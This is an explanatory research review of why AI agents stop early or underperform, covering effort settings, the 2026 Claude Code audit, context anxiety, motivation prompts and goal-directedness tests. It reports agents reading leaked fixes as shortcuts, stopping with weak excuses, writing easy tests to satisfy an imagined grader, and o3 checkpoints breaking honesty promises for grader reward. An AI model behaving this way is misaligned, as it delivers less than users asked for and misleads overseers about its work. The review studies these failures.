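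Turning reasoning off did not reliably reduce the total work either. On tasks it could solve at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. An evaluator who wants to fit an effort-cost model therefore has to decide which kind of effort to count, such as the amount of reasoning per step or the number of steps.

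GPT-5.6 Sol also took more shortcuts at higher effort settings. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally included the correct fixes in the project's history, and the agent read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the second-highest level. If agents looked up answers to avoid work, they should have done so most at low effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

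*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the effort setting made little difference on some shorter problems. On arithmetic, two models wrote about the same amount at low and high effort, though the amount varied greatly between kinds of task. The paper interprets the setting as an upper limit and says training determines how much the model reasons about each problem. This conflicts with the idea that the setting is a multiplier, perhaps because the models and tasks differed. Under either interpretation, raising the setting does not change how the model weighs its work.

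### Claude Code in spring 2026

A change in how diligently Claude Code worked provided a natural experiment in the spring of 2026. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 of its sessions and 234,760 tool calls. According to knowledge-space, a website that summarises the audit, Claude Code went from reading 6.6 files per edit to 2.0. The share of edits it made without first reading the file rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it about 12 times as often.

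Laurenzo's team also searched for phrases that suggested the agent was avoiding work. Over 17 days, they found that it disclaimed responsibility for a fault 73 times, asked whether to continue 40 times, and proposed a good place to stop 18 times. These counts are rough because the summary's categories do not add up to its stated total of 173.

*The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the audit, points out that the weights of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not changed. The cause was therefore probably in the software around it, where Anthropic had made several changes.

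| Date in 2026 | Change | End |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The model decides how long to think on each turn ("adaptive thinking") | Users can switch it off |
| 3 or 4 March | The default effort level falls from high to medium | Reversed 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for over an hour | Fixed 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction limits text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Removed 20 April |

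Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to the last three changes, and says the company lowered the default effort because long thinking periods made the program appear frozen. The bug made the agent keep working while it lost its record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users saw this as forgetfulness and odd tool choices. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms because each change affected different sessions at different times.

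These changes probably explain many complaints but not the whole audit. The limit on words came after Laurenzo had published, and her team used the maximum effort level, so a lower default should not have affected them. The audit found that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, when only adaptive thinking had changed. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, named adaptive thinking as a possible influence, and *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that he later conceded it sometimes gave a turn no reasoning. He also warned that Anthropic had begun hiding the agent's thinking from stored logs, which could mislead an audit. That might distort the figures for thinking, but not the number of files the agent read.

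The audit's author replied in the same discussion that the decline continued with adaptive thinking switched off, and accused Anthropic of reducing thinking when its computers were busy. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denies that the changes were tied to limited computing power. Anthropic did have an economic incentive to save tokens. Laurenzo's use in March would have cost $42,121 at its per-token prices, but she paid $400 for a subscription.

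The episode is good evidence that an agent can become much less diligent while its weights stay the same, but the cause is unclear because the changes overlapped and the audit covered one team with no comparison group. Anthropic later got clearer evidence about the word limits by removing individual lines from the instructions. Its engineers found that the limits had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limits restricted only what the agent wrote, yet they made its work worse. The agent may have been using the text between tool calls to plan, or it may have interpreted the limits as a reason to do less work on the task.

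### Running short of context or time

An agent may also stop because it expects to run out of context. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of space left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". The model gave very precise estimates of how many tokens remained, but they were consistently too low. A reminder at the start of the prompt was not enough to keep it from finishing early, so the engineers repeated it at the end.

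Cognition found a better solution by enabling a context window of a million tokens while still limiting use to 200,000. The model then behaved normally. The work was no easier and the agent could use no more tokens than before, so its belief about its limit apparently affected when it stopped. Cognition gives no counts, and the model is more than a year old, but this is closer to a causal test than most evidence about early stopping.

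Training can reward a model for finishing before its context window fills. *FrogNano* gives half the usual reward to a run that solves its task but reaches a limit before the agent ends it. *Apriel-Reasoner* always applies the full length penalty to an answer that reaches the maximum length unfinished. A model trained on such rewards would stop too soon if it underestimated its remaining space, even without an effort cost. But context limits cannot explain every early stop. Users of Opus 4.6 have seen it make poor excuses to stop long before filling a million-token window, sometimes just after it had checked their conditions for stopping and found them unmet.

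Agents are also bad at predicting how long their work will take. Experimenters asked coding agents to predict how many minutes each task would take, then timed them. On tasks completed almost perfectly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. Agents were much better at estimating how long they had already worked. Those that could check a clock were nearly always right, and those that had only the times recorded in their logs were off by a few per cent. The errors grew considerably when the experimenters gave models transcripts with all mention of time removed.

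An agent that expects a job to take ten times longer than it will could overestimate the effort cost by the same factor. But *BAGEN* found that models tend to underestimate how many more tokens they need, which should make them too willing to continue. Neither result shows that agents use these estimates when deciding whether to stop.

The time agents spent working is more informative. When they had to rebuild programs from compiled versions, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored higher. Sol's behaviour looks like a habit, though its harness may be partly responsible, since Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

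### Explanations without an effort cost

Chance alone can end long runs early. An agent can decide at any step that it has finished, and a single wrong decision to stop ends the run, while a wrong decision to continue adds only one more step. If the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each step, it has a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps but only 13% for 200. Long tasks would be cut short most often, even though the agent was not weighing anything. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because some agents keep stopping early after users firmly tell them to be thorough.

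A more specific error is mistaking a first success for completion. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* cites the observation that agents tend to declare a task done at the first sign of progress, such as one passing test, even if the task covers many files. This error fits the tendency to stop soon after handing in work. If it is the cause, giving an agent a full list of requirements to check should help, but offering it a larger reward should make little difference.

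Agents may sometimes stop because they are imitating people. Models learn from human writing, in which people put things off until tomorrow and reports end with suggestions for future work. Claude Code's talk of a "natural checkpoint" or of continuing in a new session resembles such writing. But the wording is weak evidence about the cause, because an agent that stopped for any other reason would also explain itself in language it learned from people.

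An agent may also be trying to satisfy an imagined grader. Fu describes agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluator would run, wrote a couple of easy tests for themselves and stopped as soon as those passed. They did what they guessed would be enough, without tampering with the grading or exploiting a loophole. Fu gives no counts, but reports that results improve considerably when a harness forces the agent to keep going.

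*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, offers a way to test for this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, because asking a model directly is unreliable when it may recognise the test. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

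The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore affected behavior much more later in training. In separate tests, the two versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30% to 32%, so an evaluator reading logs would probably miss some cases.

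Højmark and colleagues studied honesty and coding style in this experiment and did not measure early stopping. Researchers could use the same method to teach one copy of the model that graders inspect every requirement and the other that graders run a quick test. If the second copy stopped sooner on identical tasks, its belief about the grader would be part of the cause. An effort cost might still be involved, because that belief explains why the agent thinks its work is good enough, but not why it stops with budget left to improve it. Even a very small penalty on tokens would be enough to explain that.

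## Whether language models behave as if effort were costly

If training gives a language model an effort cost, the model should avoid laborious tasks when it has a choice and do less when success seems unlikely. Researchers have looked for both behaviors, mostly in models that answer questions or solve puzzles, which are much cheaper to test than agents that work for hours.

### Asking models how motivated they are

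In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting from one to a billion. In separate sessions, each model attempted the tasks and chose one task from each of 1,500 pairs. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral) were already old when the study appeared in March 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones.

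When a model rated its motivation for the same task twice, the two ratings correlated at 0.88 on average, so the ratings were not random. Models rated coding tasks high and repetitive tasks low. One model said it was not motivated to count to a billion because of the task's "repetitive and time-intensive nature". The low rating might reflect an effort cost, but it might also reflect inability, since no model could finish the count.

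The ratings loosely predicted the models' choices. On average, the task a model chose was rated about 12 points higher than the one it turned down, but the chosen task had the higher rating in only 57.6% of pairs (ties may have lowered this figure). The researchers told each model to do the task it chose, but stopped it before it started.

The motivation ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, which GPT-4o graded. The correlation with overall performance was 0.33 for ratings made before the task and up to 0.41 for those made afterwards. The later ratings may partly have been a judgement of the model's answer, which it could read by then. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance, and ability could explain some of it. The tasks included physical actions and illegal requests, which a model would both rate low and do badly at. The models' ratings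 of their mastery of each task correlated at 0.78 with their motivation ratings.

Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence or two before a task to raise or lower motivation. In the choice experiment, they gave one task in each pair a promise of $1,000, a threat of punishment or a statement that the task was futile. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the task with the added text. Without added text, the share was 50%.

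| Model | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Futile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the models tended to choose the task that carried a threat of punishment, whereas a person free to choose would normally avoid it. The models may have treated the threat as a sign that the task was important.

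Calling a task futile or meaningless also made all five models write shorter answers, which GPT-4o rated lower for effort and overall performance. Encouragement, a sense of purpose and promised money all raised the motivation ratings but had mixed effects on the work. Threatening to take money away had a larger effect than promising money for every model except Llama.

It is easier to explain why discouragement worked than why encouragement often did not. The futility text said the task was probably too difficult for the model, its effort would make no real difference and there was "no point in trying hard". A model that follows instructions could read this as permission to do less. Encouragement had less room to help, because the researchers cut answers off at 1,000 tokens and a model may already do short tasks about as well as it can. The results therefore show that a prompt can lower a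 model's effort, but not that the model was weighing effort against reward.

### Difficulty and stakes in newer models

Models differ in whether they prefer easy work. Claude Opus 4 showed a weak preference for easier tasks when Anthropic had it choose between pairs, according to *Do LLMs have stable preferences*. Claude Mythos Preview seems to prefer harder ones. *Task Preferences*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that its choices among 3,600 invented tasks correlated more highly with difficulty than any other tested model's. It was also the first to show a clear preference for tasks with more autonomous exploration. But a model that prefers difficult tasks may still avoid long or tedious ones. It could, for example, choose a hard proof over an easy one and still skip most of the files in a folder of 80.

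In an exploratory analysis, *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that ten models used when deciding how to divide work between people and AI. Nine of the ten used fewer tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models work harder for larger rewards, because the models themselves had nothing to gain. High stakes may also have made the decision easier by making accuracy clearly more important than a person's enjoyment of the work. All ten models used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

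Token counts are an especially misleading measure of effort when comparing different models, because the most successful model may use few tokens. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots. GPT-6 Astra was the most successful and used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. Stronger models concentrated their thinking on the hard puzzles, but weaker ones thought for almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones.

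### Shorter reasoning on the hardest puzzles

Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent limits on models' abilities may really be a lack of effort. They cite a much-disputed finding from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that models think less about the hardest puzzles. The Apple team tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $N$ disks takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves.

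As the puzzles got harder, the models used more thinking tokens until they were close to failing every time. Beyond that point they used fewer, although most runs were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We would expect this pattern from a model that gives up when success looks unlikely.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment confused what models could not do with what they chose not to do. Some of the puzzles had no solution. For example, six or more pairs of people cannot cross the river under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. When someone else replicated the Tower of Hanoi test, a model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually got it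 right in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

If Lawsen is right, the models could solve the puzzle but would not write out the whole answer, which is close to an effort cost. At 15 disks, the length of the answer is a good reason to stop, because listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, and most of the models could use only 64,000. But models began to fail at around eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have left.

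Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of the paper, which leaves out the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles. They point out that the lists of moves usually went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Models did no better when they were given the algorithm and only had to carry it out. A model that stopped to save effort would leave a list that was correct but unfinished, so most of these failures look more like errors than reluctance. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and a model can recite the program without being able to follow it.

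Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model did not need to write a long answer. It still struggled from about eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request on puzzles it could not solve. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens on puzzles they were failing, often moving the same disks back and forth. In the river-crossing puzzle, the model used the most tokens on the solvable versions where it succeeded least often. So even a single model did not consistently use fewer tokens when it was likely to fail.

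### Longer failures in models, longer successes in people

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems. The main data came from 400 visual puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from examples how to transform a grid of coloured squares. Problems that took people longer also tended to get longer reasoning from the models. The difference appeared when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, using an equation of this form:

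$$\log t = \text{puzzle} + \text{solver} + \beta c + \beta_M\,(c \times M)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the attempt, in seconds for people and tokens for models. $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $M$ is 1 for a model. The puzzle term allows for some puzzles taking longer than others, and the solver term for differences between people and each of the models. When Wang analysed people alone, $\beta$ was 0.24, so their successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. In the joint analysis, $\beta_M$ was −0.66, which was enough to reverse the pattern, so models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

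Many people seem to have failed because they gave up quickly. In the shortest quarter of failed attempts, the typical person edited the grid 16 times, compared with 79 in the longest. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful ones of similar length.

Results on two other kinds of problem were less clear. On questions about everyday physical and social situations, the models' failures were again longer than their successes, but the difference for people was small and uncertain. On questions about how things relate to one another, successes were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately, and only the joint analysis showed a difference between the groups. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on those questions.

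A model can give up sooner when success looks unlikely and still have failures that are longer than its successes. Suppose a model works on a puzzle until it finds an answer it can verify or reaches 20,000 tokens. Its failures are all 20,000 tokens long and its successes are shorter. If the model sets a limit of 10,000 tokens on a puzzle that looks hopeless, failures on that puzzle are still longer than successes, even though the model gives up sooner than it does on other puzzles. The human pattern requires something else, such as persistence that varies widely between attempts, so that many failures come from people who hardly tried.

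Wang's results therefore count against the idea that reasoning models fail mostly by giving up quickly, but they do not show whether models give up sooner when they are less likely to succeed. The Tower of Hanoi experiments come closer to testing this because they tracked the same model as its chances of success fell, but their results were mixed.

Models can also persist for too long. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding about mathematics competition problems to which a model gave both right and wrong answers. For 72% of these problems, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

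Wang explains the difference between people and models by what each expects to gain from more work. Models might persist because they expect too much from the next step, because their effort cost is low, or because training rewarded length itself. Wang proposes assigning random token budgets to repeated attempts at the same problem. If success stops rising with the budget while the reasoning keeps getting longer, the extra work is wasted. Each model in Wang's data attempted each problem only once, and most models failed most of the visual puzzles, so this experiment would also show whether the pattern holds within a single model.

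None of these experiments tests an agent that has to decide whether a job is finished. A reasoning model working on a puzzle can detect that it has no answer yet, while an agent on a long project usually has some work it could submit. This difference may explain why reasoning models keep working on puzzles they cannot solve and agents stop with much of their budget left.

### A shared process or an imitation

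When a model does less after reading that its task is futile, it may be continuing the text as stories about discouraged people usually do. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) set out three criteria that evidence must meet to show that the model is doing more than this: cause, alternatives and correspondence.

The cause criterion is met if the agent changed and its history caused the change. To test this, the experimenter compares the agent with an identical copy that did not have that history. The comparison should show whether the agent lost an ability or only became less inclined to use it, and whether the change persists in a new conversation. If the change does not persist, the text in the context was producing it and the model itself had not changed.

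The alternatives criterion is whether anything other than a process shared with people could explain the change. For a language model, the most important alternative is imitation of its training text. To test this, the experimenter shows the same input to models from other developers and asks them to predict how a person would respond. If their predictions match the result, the experiment cannot distinguish a shared process from imitation, because both explanations predict that result.

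Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict the results of a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after reading a relaxation text. The models predicted the direction and size of both changes. The published scores are therefore what a well-read person with no special knowledge of GPT-4 would expect, whether or not GPT-4 had anything like anxiety.

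The forecast works only if the other models can read what the agent read. When training has changed an agent's weights, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", which is the same model from before the training, with a description of the training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, reading about the training was enough to produce the effect.

To meet the correspondence criterion, the experimenter has to show which human process the change matches. This requires naming a theory and its rivals, then finding an intervention for which they predict different results. Researchers used this method in rats to choose between the two theories of learned helplessness. An intervention does not help if the forecasts also predict its result, because imitation would produce the same result.

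Schulz and Scheuber applied these criteria to 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in one. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy, but none of the studies of machines trained on text had run a test that ruled out imitation. In nine studies, no such test was needed, either because the agents had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. Three studies compared rival theories, but none reached a clear answer. The audit includes Schulz's own experiment with yoked copies, which also did not rule out imitation because it had no told copy. Language models coded the studies, but two models from different developers agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43.

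### How the motivation study fares

Nahum and colleagues' experiment with added text meets the cause criterion reasonably well. The same model did the same tasks with and without the text, so the text caused the difference. The text probably changed the model's disposition, because a sentence about futility does not remove an ability. The effect should vanish in a new conversation, since the weights stayed the same. The correlations between ratings and performance are weaker evidence of cause, because they compare tasks and involve no change in the model.

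The study rules out some of the less important alternative explanations. For example, the researchers randomised the order of the two tasks in each choice, so a habit of picking the first one cannot explain the results. But they did not test for imitation, and some of their findings make it plausible. They asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for a typical person and at 0.39 with those for a typical AI system. The models even gave a high motivation rating to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. That rating probably comes from what people write about volunteering.

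Other models asked to forecast these results would probably predict that a model does less when told not to bother, and that a threatened loss affects it more than a promised gain, because psychologists have written a great deal about both effects in people. The mixed results of encouragement are more interesting, since imitation of people would not easily explain them if the other models had predicted a clear improvement.

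The study does not compare theories that could explain the effect. The futility text lowers the expected chance of success, says that effort has no influence on the result, and also discourages trying. An effort cost, learned helplessness and plain obedience would each lead to less work in response to this text. Testing its three elements in separate texts would be an easy improvement.

Imitating discouraged people may interfere with an agent's work as much as an effort cost would. An agent with a long record of failures in its context might stop because people in such records tend to stop. Rewording or removing the record should help in that case, while an agent with an effort cost should respond to easier work or a larger reward.

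### An effort task for agents

Nobody seems to have given agents an effort task that varies reward, length and difficulty separately and then fitted a model to their choices. Nahum and colleagues varied the reward but not the amount of work in a given task. Sun and colleagues varied reasoning effort and measured cost and success, but offered no rewards. They also found that agents often failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort, so experimenters cannot assume that more effort always improves an agent's chances.

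A suitable job would consist of many similar pieces, such as checking invoices against a ledger. Its length is the number of invoices, and its difficulty is how hard the errors are to spot. Long jobs normally fail more often than short ones, which would confuse length with risk. To prevent this, a checker could let the agent correct its mistakes, so that its chance of success stayed about the same at every length. The experiment could then go like this:

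1. The agent does sample jobs at every length and difficulty, with no option to refuse, so that the experimenter can measure its chance of success and the tokens it needs.
2. It gets an offer that states the length, difficulty and reward of a job, and accepts or declines.
3. If it accepts, it has to do the job, though it can stop partway and lose the reward.
4. If it declines, it gets a few points and the next offer. The run continues, so a habit of ending runs early cannot pass for a refusal to work.

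The earlier choice rule needs separate terms for length and difficulty:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-(b + r\,pR - k_L L - k_D D)\bigr)}$$

$R$ is the reward, $p$ is the measured chance of success, $L$ is the number of invoices and $D$ is their difficulty. As before, $b$ is the acceptance bias and $r$ is the reward sensitivity. $k_L$ is the effort cost of length, and $k_D$ is the effort cost of difficulty beyond its effect on the chance of success.

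Suppose the agent succeeds at 95% of easy jobs ($D = 0$) and 50% of hard ones ($D = 1$). Four imaginary agents would respond to four offers as follows.

| Agent | 20 easy, 10 points | 100 easy, 10 points | 20 hard, 10 points | 100 easy, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes long jobs (b = 0, r = 0.4, k_L = 0.04, k_D = 0) | 95% | 45% | 77% | 97% |
| Dislikes hard jobs (b = 0, r = 0.4, k_L = 0, k_D = 3) | 98% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
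| Low acceptance bias (b = −4, r = 0.4, k_L = 0, k_D = 0) | 45% | 45% | 12% | 97% |
| Ignores reward (b = 3, r = 0, k_L = 0.04, k_D = 0) | 90% | 27% | 90% | 27% |

The agent that penalizes long jobs and the agent with a low acceptance bias both accept the long job for 10 points 45% of the time, but only the agent with the low acceptance bias often refuses the short job too. Doubling the reward leads both to accept the long job, but has no effect on the agent that avoids long jobs regardless of reward.

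It is hard to know what would count as a reward for a model. Points have no value to it unless training has taught it to respond to them, so a fitted $r$ near zero could mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong reward. The experiment should therefore vary several possible rewards, such as points, how much the user says the job matters, and whether other work depends on it. The experimenter could also train a copy of the model to earn points, but the results might not apply to the original.

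Imitation is a problem here too, since anyone could guess how a worker would respond to an offer of 100 tedious invoices for little pay. It would be better if some offers gave a coloured label instead of the job's length, so that the agent could learn only by doing the jobs that blue ones take five times as many tool calls. Models from other developers could then read the same record and predict the agent's choices, and the choices they got wrong would be the most informative.

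Before trusting the fitted parameters, the experimenter should use them to predict the agent's responses to offers left out of the fitting. A stricter test is to give the agent an ordinary long task without offering it a choice. If the parameters describe an effort cost that the agent weighs, they should also help predict how much of the task it leaves undone.

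## Measuring how fully an agent uses its abilities

An agent's unfinished work is hard to interpret, because a weak agent that tries hard can leave as much undone as a strong one that barely tries. Handgrip experiments avoid this problem by expressing each squeeze as a share of the person's maximum force. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a similar test for language models. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing the model's score with the score it would reach if it fully used its abilities.

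### A score relative to ability

The measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score at full use of ability} - \text{random score}}$$

Each score is an average over many attempts, and the random score is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random. A result of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its abilities allow. A result above 1 means the evaluator underestimated those abilities.

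Suppose random play scores 12. One agent scores 16 and would score 18 if it fully used its ability, so its goal-directedness is $(16-12)/(18-12) = 0.67$. A weaker agent scores 14, the best it can do, so its goal-directedness is $(14-12)/(14-12) = 1$, and it would need more skill to score higher.

The measure is unreliable for agents with very little ability. If an agent's best possible score is 12.5, an error of 0.25 in its actual score changes the result by 0.5. If its best possible score is 12, the result is undefined.

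### Estimating the score at full ability

Nobody can directly observe the score a model would get if it used its full ability, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it using tasks that divide into parts. They tested the model on each part alone, then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had alone.

The tasks take place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions say that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

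Repeating a measurement helps a lot when blocks are similar in height. If one block is 8.5 cm tall and another is 8 cm, a single reading of each identifies the taller block 67% of the time. Averaging five readings of each raises this to 83%, and averaging twenty raises it to 97%.

For the two-block tower, the estimate works like this:

1. The model measures one block as its only task and states the height. The researchers record the error and repeat the test with other blocks.
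2. A simulation takes the true block heights from a tower task that the model attempted, and adds one of the recorded errors to each.
3. The simulation picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and records the true height of a tower made from them.
4. After 10,000 repetitions, the average height is the score at full use of ability. Picking two blocks at random gives the random score.

In the other three tasks, the model must divide all the blocks between two towers and make the shorter one as tall as possible. One version gives the heights and asks only for the best arrangement. Another also makes the model build the towers, while the software randomly changes 20% of its actions and sometimes interrupts with text from Wikipedia. The hardest version adds noisy measurements. The researchers again tested the parts separately, such as listing possible arrangements, calculating their heights,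 choosing the best one and building it.

### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks with noisy measurements, but the difference was within the margin of error. Several models used their full ability when they knew the heights and only had to state an arrangement.

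Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none and built a poor pair of towers. Extra readings carried no penalty, and the model had written that it should probably take more, so neither a need to ration readings nor a failure to recognize their value explains why it stopped.

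Taking fewer readings can also be sensible, because someone building a tall tower doesn't need to know the exact height of an obviously short block. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once, and built the best possible tower. Counting readings therefore overstates the problem, but most models also built worse towers than the simulation predicted.

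More able models were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers to a given plan almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors when tested on building alone, but did about as well on the full task, so they scored higher for goal-directedness.

### Persistence and encouragement

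Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence by asking models to stack 15 blocks and making the tower collapse partway. The model could then stop or start again. An earlier version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, while Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after a fall at 11 and finished. The models' ranking on persistence mostly matched their ranking on goal-directedness, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested.

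After the collapse, models received a message attributing it to strong winds that were making construction "very difficult". A model that stopped may have believed the message and judged that another attempt would probably fail, so the test doesn't measure persistence alone.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) studied how newer models respond when 15% of their actions fail at random. Claude Sonnet 5 retried the failed action immediately 71.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 retried it at some point 58.6% of the time. When other difficulties were added, including changes in what the tools did, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 43.6%. Those changes made it harder to tell a temporary fault from a permanent one, so retrying depends partly on ability.

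Encouragement had a limited effect on the block tasks. Adding "Really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The effects were clearest with five blocks, but even the encouraged model did far worse than the simulation predicted it could. The model took five readings in each of two published runs of the single-block task, one with each message.

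In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Promising the models money had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But the models nearly always got four of the tasks right, so they had little room to improve on those. On the harder ones, such as counting the zeros in a large table, they may have lacked the ability to do better. The researchers also counted any answer longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, which limited how much extra work a model could do.

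### Combining subtasks may be a separate ability

The simulation assumes that a model that can do each part of a task can also combine the parts. If combining them takes a separate ability, the agent that scored 16 might be doing its best even though the simulation predicts 18. In that case, its true goal-directedness would be 1 rather than 0.67.

Training experiments support this objection. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained a small model to answer questions from memory and from supplied text. On questions that needed both, it did far worse than a model trained directly on such questions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to solve chains of problems only if its earlier training had included short chains, even though it could already solve each problem on its own. The paper notes a conflicting result from another study.

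Everitt and colleagues reply that their models nearly always knew how to approach the whole task, although in three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. This reply is convincing for the two-block tower, where the model only has to measure the blocks and pick the two tallest, but less so for the harder tasks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated that three blocks were 6, 8 and 6 cm tall. The best arrangement was the 8 cm block alone and the other two together, but the model put the 8 cm block with one of the others. More measurements would not have corrected this mistake. The model may have been unable to find the better arrangement, or it may not have bothered to compare all three possible arrangements.

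The single-block test checks only part of an agent's ability to decide how many readings to take. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) finds that newer agents also divide noisy measurements badly between testing new options and re-testing old ones. On one test problem, all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored below a comparison method, though GPT-6.1 Sol beat it on another problem.

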